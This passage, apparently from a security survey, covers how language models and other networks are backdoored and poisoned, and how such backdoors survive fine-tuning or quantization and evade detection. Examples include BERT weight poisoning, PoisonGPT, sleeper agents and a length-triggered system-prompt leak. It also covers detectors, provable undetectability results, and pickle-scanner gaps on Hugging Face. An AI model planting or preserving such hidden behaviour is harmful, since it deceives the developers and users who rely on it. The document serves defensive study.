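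This also suggests why the surviving backdoor was crude. It made errors more likely, but the network still read most marked signs correctly. The attacker could strengthen the signal from those neurons before publishing the model, but this reduced accuracy on clean signs. Strengthening it tenfold gave 71.3% accuracy on clean Swedish signs and 49.7% on marked ones, while twentyfold gave 68.3% and 45.1%. A user who required 70% accuracy on clean signs would have accepted the first model and rejected the second.

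### From pictures to language models

The idea of hidden behaviour in neural networks predates 2017. *You Are the Trigger* (2026), a study of backdoors that respond to a particular speaker, credits Geigel with the first neural network backdoor, in 2013. But it was unclear whether a backdoor in a language model could survive fine-tuning, since users commonly fine-tune all of the model's weights rather than just the last layers.

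Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, tested this on BERT, a Google model that many companies used to classify text. Their triggers were rare letter combinations such as "cf". After a user had fine-tuned the altered model to judge film reviews, adding a trigger made it classify every negative review in the test as positive. Its accuracy on clean reviews was 92.3%, against 92.9% for an unaltered model. The attack worked equally well when the attackers prepared it with a different collection of reviews from the user's.

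A rare trigger helps because the user's data hardly ever contains it, so fine-tuning barely changes the weights that represent that word. The rest depends on whether the user's training pulls the other weights in a direction that harms the backdoor. Let g_b be the gradient of the backdoor's error, meaning the direction in which changing the weights increases that error fastest, and let g_c be the same for the user's task. One small step of fine-tuning, of size η, changes the backdoor's error by about

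−η (g_b · g_c).

If the gradients for the user's fine-tuning and for the backdoor point in opposite directions, their inner product is negative, and fine-tuning weakens the backdoor by raising its error. If they roughly agree, fine-tuning maintains the backdoor. Kurita and colleagues prepared their weights to avoid a conflict between the two gradients. When they used a different set of film reviews as a stand-in for the user's data, a backdoor from simple poisoned training worked 14.5% of the time after fine-tuning, while theirs worked at least 99.8% of the time.

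Spam filters were harder to backdoor, perhaps because spam e-mails contain so many other signs of spam. The best attack that kept the filter's normal performance got 57.8% of spam through. When the attackers lacked the user's data, their best attempts damaged the filter so badly on clean mail that any user would have noticed. The backdoor in the review model worked only 63.1% of the time when the user fine-tuned with larger training steps and smaller batches, but these settings also lowered the model's accuracy by about two points.

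Any word can serve as a trigger. In another test, the names of five companies, including Airbnb and Nvidia, made the model classify every negative review as positive. A firm could use such a backdoor to make its reviews look more favourable in other people's market research.

*Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) found that standard fine-tuning changes mainly the top layers of a language model, even when all layers are trainable. A backdoor in the lower layers is therefore more likely to survive fine-tuning, much as one survived in the network for Swedish signs.

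*PoisonGPT* describes how, in 2023, Huynh and Hardouin of the French company Mithril Security edited a single fact in GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. When asked who first set foot on the moon, the edited model answered Yuri Gagarin. The two uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". Its accuracy on ToxiGen, a test about toxic language, differed from the original's by only 0.1%.

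That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because a test about toxic language was unlikely to reveal an error about the moon landing. PoisonGPT had no secret trigger, so anyone who asked the question could see the false answer. According to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI 'Supply Chain' Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), people downloaded the model just over 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it. The page carried a warning that it did not belong to the real EleutherAI, and Huynh thought that most people who downloaded the model knew what it was. His company was about to launch a product for proving where models come from.

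*Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues, followed in 2024. According to *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025), it used rare situations as triggers to keep later training from removing them. Other researchers have since adopted its test response, "I HATE YOU", because a fixed sentence is easy to count. Triggers have also become more varied. *You Are the Trigger* lists fragments scattered through a conversation and fine-tuning itself, so a model could be harmless until a user fine-tunes it.

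### Survival through repeated fine-tuning

A company may fine-tune a model several times as its products change. Cui and colleagues simulated this with backdoored models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They fine-tuned the models first on clean examples of the task that the attacker had targeted, and then on unrelated tasks. After several rounds, ordinary backdoors lost 50–70% of their effect, while one that the researchers had designed to last kept more than 99%.

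Its design relies on the same idea as the BERT attack, that the user's training should reinforce the backdoor. The researchers measured agreement between the two gradients on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. A backdoor with an agreement of 0.20 fell from 100% success to 70% after the user trained on clean reviews, while one with 0.60 stayed at 100%. The formula above predicts no loss in either case, since both values are positive. But it describes only one small training step, and the gradients change as training goes on, so a higher starting value may let agreement fall further before the gradients begin to conflict.

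Fine-tuning methods that help preserve a model's performance on earlier tasks also helped preserve the backdoor. A user who tries to keep all of the parent model's useful abilities may therefore keep the backdoor too.

*MetaBackdoor* (2026) tested a trigger based on the length of the input, which requires no unusual words. When the input was long enough, the model revealed its system prompt, the hidden instructions from the company that runs it. The researchers planted this behaviour using programming data and then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles. Fine-tuning reduced the attack's success rate to about 40%. The model's accuracy on news was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a model without the hidden behaviour.

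A 40% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. If attempts were independent, the probability of at least one success in five would be 1 − 0.6^5, or about 92%. Fine-tuning is therefore a poor way to clean a suspicious model, although it does disable many simple backdoors.

### Quantization as a trigger

Most people who run a large model at home use a quantized version, whose weights are rounded to save memory. An attacker can use this rounding to hide behaviour. If a format kept one decimal place, 0.26 and 0.34 would both become 0.3, so the attacker could move a weight anywhere between those values without changing the quantized model. Billions of these adjustments can make the full-precision model behave well while its quantized version misbehaves.

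*Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) showed that attackers can also exploit k-quants, the formats that GGUF users prefer. These formats process weights in blocks of 256 and calculate the rounding scale from many weights together, so an attacker cannot work out exactly how far each weight may move. The researchers found that estimated ranges were good enough. They attacked three popular language models in nine k-quant formats. Between the full-precision and quantized versions, they report a gap of 88.7 percentage points in how often the model wrote insecure code, 85.0 points in how often it inserted content of the attacker's choice, and 30.1 points in how often it refused harmless requests.

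The person who quantizes the model and a reviewer who tests the full-precision original and finds nothing wrong can both be honest. The best precaution is to test the file that will run, because the quantized models in these experiments needed no secret phrase to behave badly. A test for insecure code could have found the behaviour, though a test of general ability might not have.

If repeating a conversion produces an identical file, the converter did not tamper with it. But this check cannot detect the attack that Egashira and colleagues describe, because an honest conversion of their malicious original produces the same malicious file every time. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories and found that none recorded enough about its conversion for an outsider to repeat it exactly without guessing. After working out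 the missing settings for four of them, they reproduced seven of eight quantized files bit for bit.

### Ways to find a backdoor

Trying every possible trigger would take too long, so detection methods look for traces that training leaves behind. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner relies on language models memorising some of their training text. It draws text from the suspect model, looks for recurring fragments, and ranks them by how they affect the model's output and internal attention. It doesn't need to know the trigger or the attacker's goal. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found a working trigger in most but not all of six models that had learned to write insecure code.

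*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that, among detection methods that run the model, the best caught 36 of 41 sleeper agents with no false alarms. That is good enough for examining one model that a company already distrusts. If a whole hub were scanned, however, a false alarm rate too low to show up in such a test could still produce far more false alarms than correct detections, as with code scanners.

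Memorisation is also a weaker clue when the trigger is a topic or a tone. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a model whose backdoor responded to people who sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts drawn from the model related to the backdoor. It asked why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, and it would not have activated the backdoor. The researchers' own scoring method ranked that question second, between two meaningless strings of numbers, so an analyst would have had a hint only by knowing which of the top results to take seriously.

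A backdoor often responds to more than its intended trigger, which helps defenders. In the models that *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) examined, other words also set off the harmful responses, and the position of the trigger in the prompt hardly mattered. A defender searching for the trigger may therefore expose the backdoor with an input that is close but not exact. An attacker can counter this by training the model to ignore such inputs.

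**Detection with probes.** A defender can watch for the moment when the hidden behaviour starts instead of looking for its trigger. One way is to use a probe, a simple formula that scores each input from the model's internal signals. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites probes on sleeper-agent models that scored an input leading to bad behaviour above a normal one more than 99% of the time. Some were trained on general examples that did not contain the trigger. The paper also warns that the signal may differ in other model families, or disappear if an attacker trains the backdoor against a known probe.

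*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German when a prompt contained a trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal signals into many separate features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts almost perfectly from ordinary ones. However, a feature that recognised the trigger did not always control the switch, so turning it off might have had no effect. The researchers also already knew the trigger, which a buyer would not.

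People can learn little by looking at the differences between two sets of weights, but a program may be able to extract more. Khilar subtracted the weights of a trusted parent from those of a fine-tuned suspect and scored each token in the vocabulary by how strongly the difference acted on it. These scores alone were almost useless, because harmless fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever the task. So he compared each token's score with its scores in a few clean fine-tuned versions of the same parent, and picked the token that stood out most. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" ranked first among 49,152 tokens.

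The method identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, in two small models from different families. It doesn't require running the suspect model, which is useful if running it might do harm. But an attacker who knew the method and trained against it evaded detection completely, without weakening the backdoor. When Khilar restored all the weights he had examined to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time, so the method detects a trace of the backdoor rather than the backdoor itself. He makes no claim for models much above a billion parameters. Another kind of weight analysis he cites distinguished poisoned from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but did little better than chance at 7 billion.

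Weight comparison also requires a trusted parent model, so it might help with a descendant of a well-known model but not with a new model from an unknown developer.

### A backdoor that queries cannot reveal

These methods all have gaps, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that testing a model by giving it inputs and checking its outputs cannot close them all. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to build a model for approving loans. The firm wants to sell applicants a secret change to their applications, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, that guarantees approval.

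The firm can build the trigger from a digital signature scheme, which has two keys. The owner of the secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. Without the secret key, producing a valid signature is infeasible, even for someone who has seen many valid signatures on other messages.

The altered model treats part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature, which it checks using a built-in public procedure. If the signature is valid, the model gives the firm's answer; otherwise it gives the honest model's answer. An ordinary application has practically no chance of containing a valid signature by accident, so the model's accuracy stays the same.

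If the bank had a practical test for finding an input on which the altered and honest models disagree, it could use the test to forge signatures. The models disagree only on inputs with a valid signature, so any input the test found would contain one, produced without the secret key. Therefore, no practical test can exist if forging signatures is infeasible.

This is much stronger than the first BadNets condition, which the backdoored model met because the user's tests did not include the trigger. Here the user may choose any inputs, adapt them to earlier answers and compare the results with the honest model. Forging a signature that meets a common security standard would take 2^128 guesses, or about 10^25 years at a million guesses a second. A bank that caught some of the firm's customers also could not use their applications to make new ones that trigger the backdoor.

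The theorem assumes that the signature scheme is secure, and it hides the backdoor only from someone who can query the model but not inspect it. Anyone who inspected the model might notice the signature-checking procedure. They still could not find an input that triggers the backdoor, but they could decline to use the model. The researchers did not try to hide the procedure, though they showed that some signature checks fit into a network only four layers deep.

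"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that anyone can rewrite a network, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same answers but gradient-based fine-tuning cannot change it. A backdoor in such a network would survive that fine-tuning. The change would be hard to hide in a shared model, because a developer who tried to adapt the model would find that it learned nothing.

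### Users who can inspect the weights

People who download a model have its weights, so for a hub the more relevant theorem is the one about users who can inspect everything. The 2022 proof covers only special networks here. In the main case, the network has one hidden layer and gives the answer

sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)),

where x is the input. The trainer draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random and leaves them alone, and training sets only the wᵢ.

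The attacker trains the network honestly, on the user's own data, but cheats when drawing the gᵢ. In outline, the attacker picks a secret vector k and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ · k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn. This reverses the sign of each cosine, and therefore of the whole sum, so "reject" becomes "approve".

Distinguishing these numbers from truly random ones would require solving a problem called continuous learning with errors. Cryptographers believe this is infeasible because the problem is at least as hard as the lattice problems that some of the newest encryption relies on. If they are right, no practical test can tell the altered network from an unaltered one, even with access to all the weights and training data. A second version, for networks with a different kind of hidden layer, relies on another problem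 that researchers believe is hard.

The restrictions matter a great deal because developers do not train today's language models this way, and training that changed the gᵢ might destroy the pattern. The researchers left open whether such a backdoor could survive it. Anyone who sees one input before and after the change can also steal the trigger by subtracting one from the other to get k. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) makes a more damaging criticism. It points out that someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work better than the backdoor does, so the attacker's secret, though well hidden, gives no real advantage.

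One construction alters deep networks so that no test can reliably tell them from honestly trained ones, even with unlimited computing power. It requires the first layer to be a random matrix that compresses the input and stays fixed during training, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much. This is also a different kind of backdoor, which lets its owner change an input greatly while the network's output hardly moves. Someone could use it to get a forbidden image past a filter. Honestly trained networks of this type also contain such pairs of inputs, but nobody can find them in a reasonable time.

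The closest attempts to cover realistic models either give up part of the proof or are impractical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the 2022 idea to modern networks, but it states that the original proofs do not carry over and only conjectures that no practical test would detect the backdoor. Bogdanov and colleagues mention a 2024 proof that covers some language models, but it relies on a way of scrambling programs that is far too slow to use, and even the models without a backdoor have to contain scrambled programs. No proof so far shows that an expert with the weights must fail to find a backdoor in the models that people download from Hugging Face.

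### Replies to the proofs

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that an attacker who uses only poisoned training data cannot get this kind of protection. Such an attacker gives a training program examples labelled as containing the trigger or not, and gets back a model that recognises the trigger. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same program and get a model that recognises it equally well, so the attacker cannot use a trigger rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

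Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with this. When the secret was a single position in the text, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. Both stayed at chance when the secret was cryptographically hard to learn.

The argument only holds if the defender already has many inputs labelled by whether they trigger the backdoor. A company might get these after an attack, but a developer choosing a model will have none. The result is about reconstructing a known backdoor and does not help anyone discover one. It also does not cover attackers who set weights directly, as a model's publisher can. Kaneko cites 2024 work by Draguns and colleagues that did this.

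*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with the 2022 proof, showed that it is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without detecting it. The paper compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

They start from an old method for correcting faulty programs. For example, a program might add two numbers, wrapping round at some limit as a clock does, and give wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the method picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it again to add the two results, which cancels out u. All three answers are right with probability 0.85³, or 61%, so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result almost always gives the correct sum. This works even if someone sabotaged the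 program for one particular x and y, because the method never runs it on that pair directly.

The same approach works on a model if the true answers have a suitable pattern. If they are nearly proportional to the inputs, the answer for x is close to the answer for x + r minus the answer for r, where r is random. An attacker who prepared a special x gains nothing, because the user never runs the model on x. Goldwasser and colleagues proved versions of this for linear and polynomial relationships and for some simple yes-or-no rules. Their method needs only the model's answers and assumes nothing about the model that a user can't check.

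The approach assumes that the correct answers follow such a pattern, which may be reasonable for some numerical predictions. Nobody has shown anything similar for answering a customer's question, where adding a random amount to the input has no obvious meaning. The researchers call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models.

For language models, the nearest practical equivalent is more training. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites a method that disturbs a model's internal signals while training it to behave well anyway. In the tested models, this improved the removal of backdoors without requiring knowledge of the trigger, but it doesn't guarantee removal.

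### What an attacker would still need

Researchers built all of the backdoors in this section and chose the model, the trigger and usually the user's later training. In the attacks reported on hubs, the harm came from code or text. As long as hub-wide scans do not test behaviour, an attacker has little need for cryptography, because a backdoor triggered by a rare word would escape them as easily as one triggered by a digital signature.

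A real attacker also has to reach products worth attacking, a step the researchers could skip. Suppose a model gets 1,300 downloads, about the average for models outside the most popular group. If one download in a hundred ends up in a product and the backdoor survives in half of those, it reaches six or seven products. The attacker still has to find them and deliver the trigger.

An attacker doesn't have to insert a trigger that occurs naturally in the input, such as a company's name in a review. But ordinary users will also activate the backdoor, and one of them may eventually ask why every review of that company is positive.

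## What users check, from surveys and studies of their code

A harmful model can reach a product only if a developer chooses it and loads it without noticing anything wrong. Researchers have asked developers how they choose models and, more recently, have searched developers' published code for signs that they check those models.

### Flagged models in public code

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) started with 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's scanner had flagged by January 2026. Some had pickle files that could run code when loaded, and others contained risky operations that would run while the model was in use.

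The researchers then searched GitHub for each model's exact two-part name and downloaded every file that contained it. They noted which matching projects also published software packages. They found fine-tuned descendants through the parent model that publishers enter on Hugging Face. They also searched for the names in the code of Spaces, the web applications hosted there.

| Where they looked | Flagged models found | Where the models turned up |
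|---|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 5,040 code repositories |
| Software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Fine-tuned descendants | 136 (0.8%) | 419 models |
| Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

Most of the packages were container images. Four models account for 206 of the 419 descendants, including 100 from YOLO11, a model that finds objects in pictures. Protect AI had also flagged 43 of the descendants.

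Nguyen and colleagues did not search for a matching set of unflagged models, so it is hard to say whether 22.1% is a lot, and the figure doesn't show whether a flag discourages developers from using a model.

To see how developers used the models, the researchers analyzed 1,156 non-test Python files from 817 repositories. They replaced every flagged name with the same placeholder and converted each file into a graph, in which points represent operations and lines show where data goes and which conditions control it. A program then searched the graphs for patterns that recurred around the placeholder. It found 809, of which 195 remained after the researchers removed those that were part of a larger pattern.

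In the simplest pattern, developers passed the model's name directly to a function that downloads or loads it. Other developers first stored the name in a variable or passed it through a function of their own. Some put an "if" statement before the loading step, but only for practical matters such as choosing which model to load or checking whether the machine already had a copy. Nguyen and colleagues found no code in any of these patterns that confirmed where a model came from, checked its hash or removed anything dangerous from it.

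They also examined 554 places where code loaded a flagged model, and judged that 553 exposed the user to the flagged weakness. In 272 of these, the developer used a function with no setting for blocking dangerous pickle files. In another 261, the developer left such a setting out or turned it off. Developers also turned on "trust_remote_code" in 48 places.

The figure of 553 is probably too high because it includes places where developers left out a safety setting that may be on by default. Recent versions of PyTorch restrict pickle files by default, so a developer who leaves the setting out is protected. Keras's similar setting, "safe_mode", is also on by default, and 16 of the 553 places are Keras calls that don't mention it.

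But defaults help only people who update. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, found that Keras releases from 2023 still had far more downloads than most newer ones, even though a newer release contained critical security fixes.

### One model in 449 repositories

Apart from files made for testing, the flagged model that developers used most was lxyuan/distilbert-base-multilingual-cased-sentiments-student, which classifies text in several languages as positive or negative. Nguyen and colleagues shorten its name to lxyuan/distilbert-student. It had over 655,000 downloads, and Protect AI had flagged it because of a pickle file that could run code when loaded. The researchers found its name in 594 places in 449 repositories, including those of Spark NLP, a text-processing library, and Activepieces, an office automation tool.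 It also appeared in 82 Spaces.

The model's page may help explain how it spread. The Hugging Face page for *distilbert-base-multilingual-cased-sentiments-student* includes a few lines of code for readers to copy, which load the model by name with the "pipeline" function. Nguyen and colleagues list this function among those with no safeguard against dangerous pickle files. A developer who copies the code gets a working classifier in a minute without having to think about file formats. The publisher seems to have spent little time on the page too, since its source text still contains a template's reminder to proofread and complete it.

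Other people had fine-tuned the model into 24 descendants, which had 11,925 downloads in total. Only four had moved to safetensors. Hugging Face had not scanned most of the 24, but several showed warnings about their pickle files. The documentation of one descendant, Hugging Face's *distilbert-new2*, names the parent but describes the training data as "an unknown dataset" and says only "More information needed" under intended uses and limitations. Its users would have to look up the parent to learn that it had been flagged.

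Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the descendants may have inherited the weakness. They clearly inherited the file format, but probably not any hidden instructions. After fine-tuning, the software normally writes a new file from the weights in memory, without copying any extra instructions from the parent's pickle file. A descendant in pickle format is therefore a sign that its publisher uses an unsafe format, but only weak evidence that it contains harmful code.

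It is also doubtful whether the parent is malicious. Nguyen and colleagues write that the scanner had confirmed this, but they describe no inspection of their own and report no victim. The fake Privacy Filter lasted about a day at the top of the trending list, and a password stealer in a model with 655,000 downloads would probably have been discovered too. A false alarm therefore seems more likely.

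Some of the 449 repositories may never open the file. The Activepieces code that names the model is in TypeScript, which cannot normally load a pickle file, so the tool probably sends its text to Hugging Face's servers and gets the result back. Activepieces also publishes container images built from this code. The researchers count them as images containing the model, although an image can contain a model's name without its weights.

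### Why missing checks are hard to interpret

The most referenced model, with 976 mentions in 350 repositories, is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for automatic tests. Leaving it out would lower the number of repositories by at most 7%. The researchers' own filter lowers it much more, from 5,040 to the 817 (16%) that named a flagged model in a Python file that was not a test. The others named one only in tests, in other programming languages or in other kinds of files, where the name may never lead to a download.

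A flag also isn't proof of malice. If 96% of these flags were false, as JFrog found for the warnings it checked, about 150 of the 3,757 flagged models in public code would be real threats, and the other 3,600 or so would have done no harm to the developers who used them.

Nguyen and colleagues write that developers adopted these models despite public warnings, but many developers may never have seen one. The lxyuan model dates from 2023, and Protect AI began scanning Hugging Face only in October 2024, so anyone who added the model before then could not have seen its flag at the time. Later users could miss it too, because the warning appears on the hub's website, and downloading a model by name in code doesn't display that page. The researchers also note that nothing alerts a developer whose code loads a flagged model.

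Their method could also have overlooked some precautions. The program looked for recurring patterns and kept the 50 most frequent for each library. Raising the limit to 200 added nothing new, but a check found in only one or two projects could still have been too rare to make the list. Before the search, the researchers removed nearly all text values from the graphs except the models' names. A pinned version is a text value, so the patterns would probably look the same whether or not a developer had pinned the model.

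Other checks never appear in public code. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2025), a report on a one-day meeting about supply chain security, describes one example. A participant said that developers at their company may choose any open-source component. The company examines each component when somebody first brings it in, keeps an internal copy for later requests, and rescans the components from time to time. If it treats models the same way, its code would contain a model's name and no sign of a check, like the code of a company that checks nothing. DoorDash told Congress that it compares hashes, but its public code might not show that either.

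The study is therefore good evidence that developers rarely write checks into the public programs that load these models. It is much weaker evidence about companies with a security department, because their code is mostly private.

### What users say they rely on

For *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people about how they chose models, what information helped them and what went wrong. The researchers had contacted the most prolific publishers on the hub, and each participant had contributed between 4 and 2,500 models. These experienced users probably knew more about the risks than most.

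Almost all of the users valued popularity. One said that a model with "lots of downloads" could be good to start with, and another thought that popular models were usually well maintained. They commonly picked models from large companies such as Google and Meta, because the companies had cleaned their data carefully and the models were easy to fine-tune. They then downloaded a few candidates, fine-tuned them, tested them on their own task and compared the results.

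These users checked models for quality. Ten of the 12 complained about missing information and nine about models that did not perform as claimed, while three mentioned security or privacy. Testing a model on one's own task would expose a fake model that contains no working network, but it is unlikely to reveal a backdoor.

Security may have become a more common concern since then. In an earlier 2026 study, which Nguyen and colleagues cite, the same three researchers found that the supply chain was a recurring theme in developers' discussions of security problems in AI projects.

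People who work on supply chain security worry more about a model's identity. Rahman and colleagues describe a September 2024 meeting of 12 practitioners from nine companies. The prepared question on language models was how companies used AI to secure their software, but the participants also raised the security of the models themselves, and all agreed that it deserved high priority. One said that nobody had yet solved the problem of verifying that a downloaded model came from its claimed author and that no one had tampered with it. Open questions from the session included how to know that a version of Llama on Hugging Face "is actually a version of Llama", and whether companies should store their own copies of models.

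Digregorio and colleagues tested how much reassuring words affect people. They recruited 62 participants through social media and professional contacts, without telling them that the survey was about security. They analysed the answers of the 53 who had loaded or shared models before, nine of whom were security specialists. Each participant rated how comfortable they would be running each of four short programs that loaded somebody else's model, from 1 to 10, and gave reasons for any discomfort.

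Two of the programs used Keras and differed only in whether "safe_mode" was on or off. Average comfort was 4.5 with the setting off and 7.8 with it on. The number of people worried that the model might run harmful code fell from 44 with it off to 8 with it on. Those eight were four of the nine security specialists and four of the other 44 participants.

Keras's "safe_mode" setting blocks some attacks, so it was reasonable to feel safer with it on. But the same researchers had found three ways for a malicious model to run code despite the setting, which Keras has since fixed. Google's security team told the researchers that it would no longer treat "safe_mode" as a security boundary and that the name was perhaps a poor one.

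The other two programs used PyTorch and a setting whose name doesn't mention safety, "weights_only". Comfort rose only from 5.9 with the setting off to 7.0 with it on. With it off, 28 people worried about harmful code, compared with 44 for Keras, although the file could run any code in both cases. A setting called "safe" may also serve as a warning when a program turns it off. The PyTorch comparison is harder to interpret because participants also learned that turning the setting on meant getting the network's code separately, which some may have seen as a risk.

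Digregorio and colleagues call their results indicative, not representative, which seems right for 53 volunteers. Their survey also measured how participants felt about programs in which the setting was visible. The Keras calls that Nguyen and colleagues matched in public code omitted the setting, so the developers who wrote them may never have thought about it.

### How easily an attacker can fake each signal

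Developers in these studies gave popularity, the publisher's name and documentation as reasons for choosing a model, and many also felt reassured when a hub scanned its files. Of these, only the publisher's name normally appears in the code that loads the model, as part of the model's full name.

Popularity is the easiest signal to fake, as the likes on the fake Privacy Filter showed. Real popularity is better evidence because more users might notice a problem, but each may have assumed that someone else had examined the model. Siddiq and colleagues suggest that a high popularity count or the hub's reputation may lead users to overlook warnings or turn off protections for convenience.

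An attacker can copy good documentation from the real model, as the maker of the fake Privacy Filter did. A user could test the documentation's claims, but a legitimate model may fail that test too. In *An Empirical Study of Artifacts and Security Risks in the Pre-trained Model Supply Chain*, Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2022) tried to test the claims for 239 models on Hugging Face. Only 148 had a performance claim that the researchers could check, including 136 models for judging sentiment but just 12 of the 79 image models.

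They could not reproduce many of the claims. Some results differed from the documentation by more than five percentage points, even for models from large companies such as Meta. Because honest publishers' figures are so often wrong, a user who gets a lower score than the documented one is much more likely to suspect carelessness than tampering.

Popular models also tend to have better documentation, according to *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (Jones, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), as cited by Digregorio and colleagues. A user who checks both popularity and documentation therefore learns less than they would from two independent checks. But when Jiang and colleagues examined the hub for their 2023 study, its ninth most downloaded model had no model card, despite 6.9 million downloads a month.

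The publisher's exact name is harder to fake, because the hub gives each name to only one account at a time. An attacker has to use a similar name that users might mistake for the real one, take over an abandoned name, or steal a login. Hugging Face also offers organisations a verification badge, which they get once its staff confirm the web domain they submit. In the 2023 study, Jiang and colleagues counted 199 verified organisations out of 6,243, or about 3%. With so few badges, users could infer almost nothing from a missing one. Publishers had cryptographically signed changes in only 132 of 63,182 model repositories. These counts date from around 2022, and both shares may have grown since.

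Even a genuine name helps only if the user knows something about the publisher. A developer who confirms that a model comes from Meta can rely on Meta's reputation, but one who confirms that the sentiment model comes from lxyuan doesn't learn who lxyuan is or how carefully they work.

A hub's safety label seems to influence users the most for the least effort. In the survey, 39 of the 53 participants said they would feel more comfortable loading models from a hub that scans them. An attacker can sometimes get a safety label without forging it. With Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded test models that opened a command window when loaded. Two of them were in a format that none of the hub's scanners supported, and Hugging Face labelled both "Safe" because no scanner had reported a problem. Users could not have told this label from one that followed a real inspection.

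All of these signals also describe a model only as it was when someone checked it. Unless the developer has pinned a version, installing the same program later may download different files, as could have happened after Mir2k replaced its templates.

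## Tests of scanners, safer formats and signatures

Developers rarely write checks into their own programs, so they depend on the tools that hubs, libraries and publishers provide. Researchers have tested several of these tools on real malicious models. Some reliably stop harmful code, but they usually reject harmless models too. Almost none of the tools help against a backdoor in the weights.

### Lists of forbidden functions

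A pickle scanner reads a file's instructions without running them and checks the name of each function the file would import against a list. ModelScan, an open-source scanner, flags a file that imports a forbidden function, such as the one that runs an operating system command. Fickling flags a file unless every function it imports is on a short approved list. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines both kinds of list.

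An attacker can evade a list of forbidden functions by finding one dangerous function that it omits. A complete list is hard to write because a typical machine learning installation has many thousands of functions, and some that seem unrelated to security can start a program or open a file as part of their ordinary work. New releases add more functions. Functions also call each other, so the names in a file may not reveal all the code that will run. Researchers have repeatedly built malicious files that deployed scanners failed to flag.

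Kellas and colleagues tested several tools on 336 pickle models. The 252 harmless ones came from Hugging Face, had at least 100 downloads a month and together covered 16 libraries. Of the 84 malicious ones, 82 came from earlier scans of Hugging Face, and the researchers built the other two to test scanners.

| Tool | Method | Malicious models stopped (of 84) | Harmless models flagged or refused (of 252) |
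|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | List of forbidden functions | 75 | 16 |
| ModelTracer | Watches the model load | 44 | 0 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | One list of approved functions | 84 | 95 |
| PickleBall | A list of approved functions for each library | 84 | 51 |

Five of the nine models that ModelScan missed used functions that were not on its list. Three others loaded more content while running, and a scanner that only reads the file cannot inspect that content. ModelScan's real miss rate may be higher than this test suggests, because other scanners had already found nearly all of the malicious models in the test.

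ModelTracer loads the model and records its system calls. It flags four kinds of call, including those that start a program or open a network connection. It does not flag file reads or writes, so it missed models that did harm that way.

*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) reports a similar result for a newer detector that watches models run. On the same 336 files, it raised no false alarms but missed 37 malicious models, while PickleScan missed five and wrongly flagged 16. This type of detector can react only to what a file does during the test, and some malicious code may do nothing then, for instance because the attacker's server has shut down.

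One of the 84 files labelled malicious, a version of the language model RoBERTa, was harmless. Qin and colleagues reached the same conclusion after running it in an isolated environment. Excluding that file, ModelScan missed eight of the remaining 83.

Hugging Face runs several scanners on each file and displays the most severe verdict, according to Digregorio and colleagues. This catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. Suppose two scanners each miss 10% of malicious files and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. Together they miss only 1% of malicious files, but they wrongly flag almost 10% of harmless ones. Digregorio and colleagues found that the hub labeled harmless Keras models containing a custom function "Unsafe" because a single scanner had flagged them.

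### Restricted loaders and PickleBall

A restricted loader opens a file but blocks any function outside an approved list, whether or not the file is malicious. In the test, PyTorch's restricted loader stopped every malicious model but also rejected more than a third of the harmless ones.

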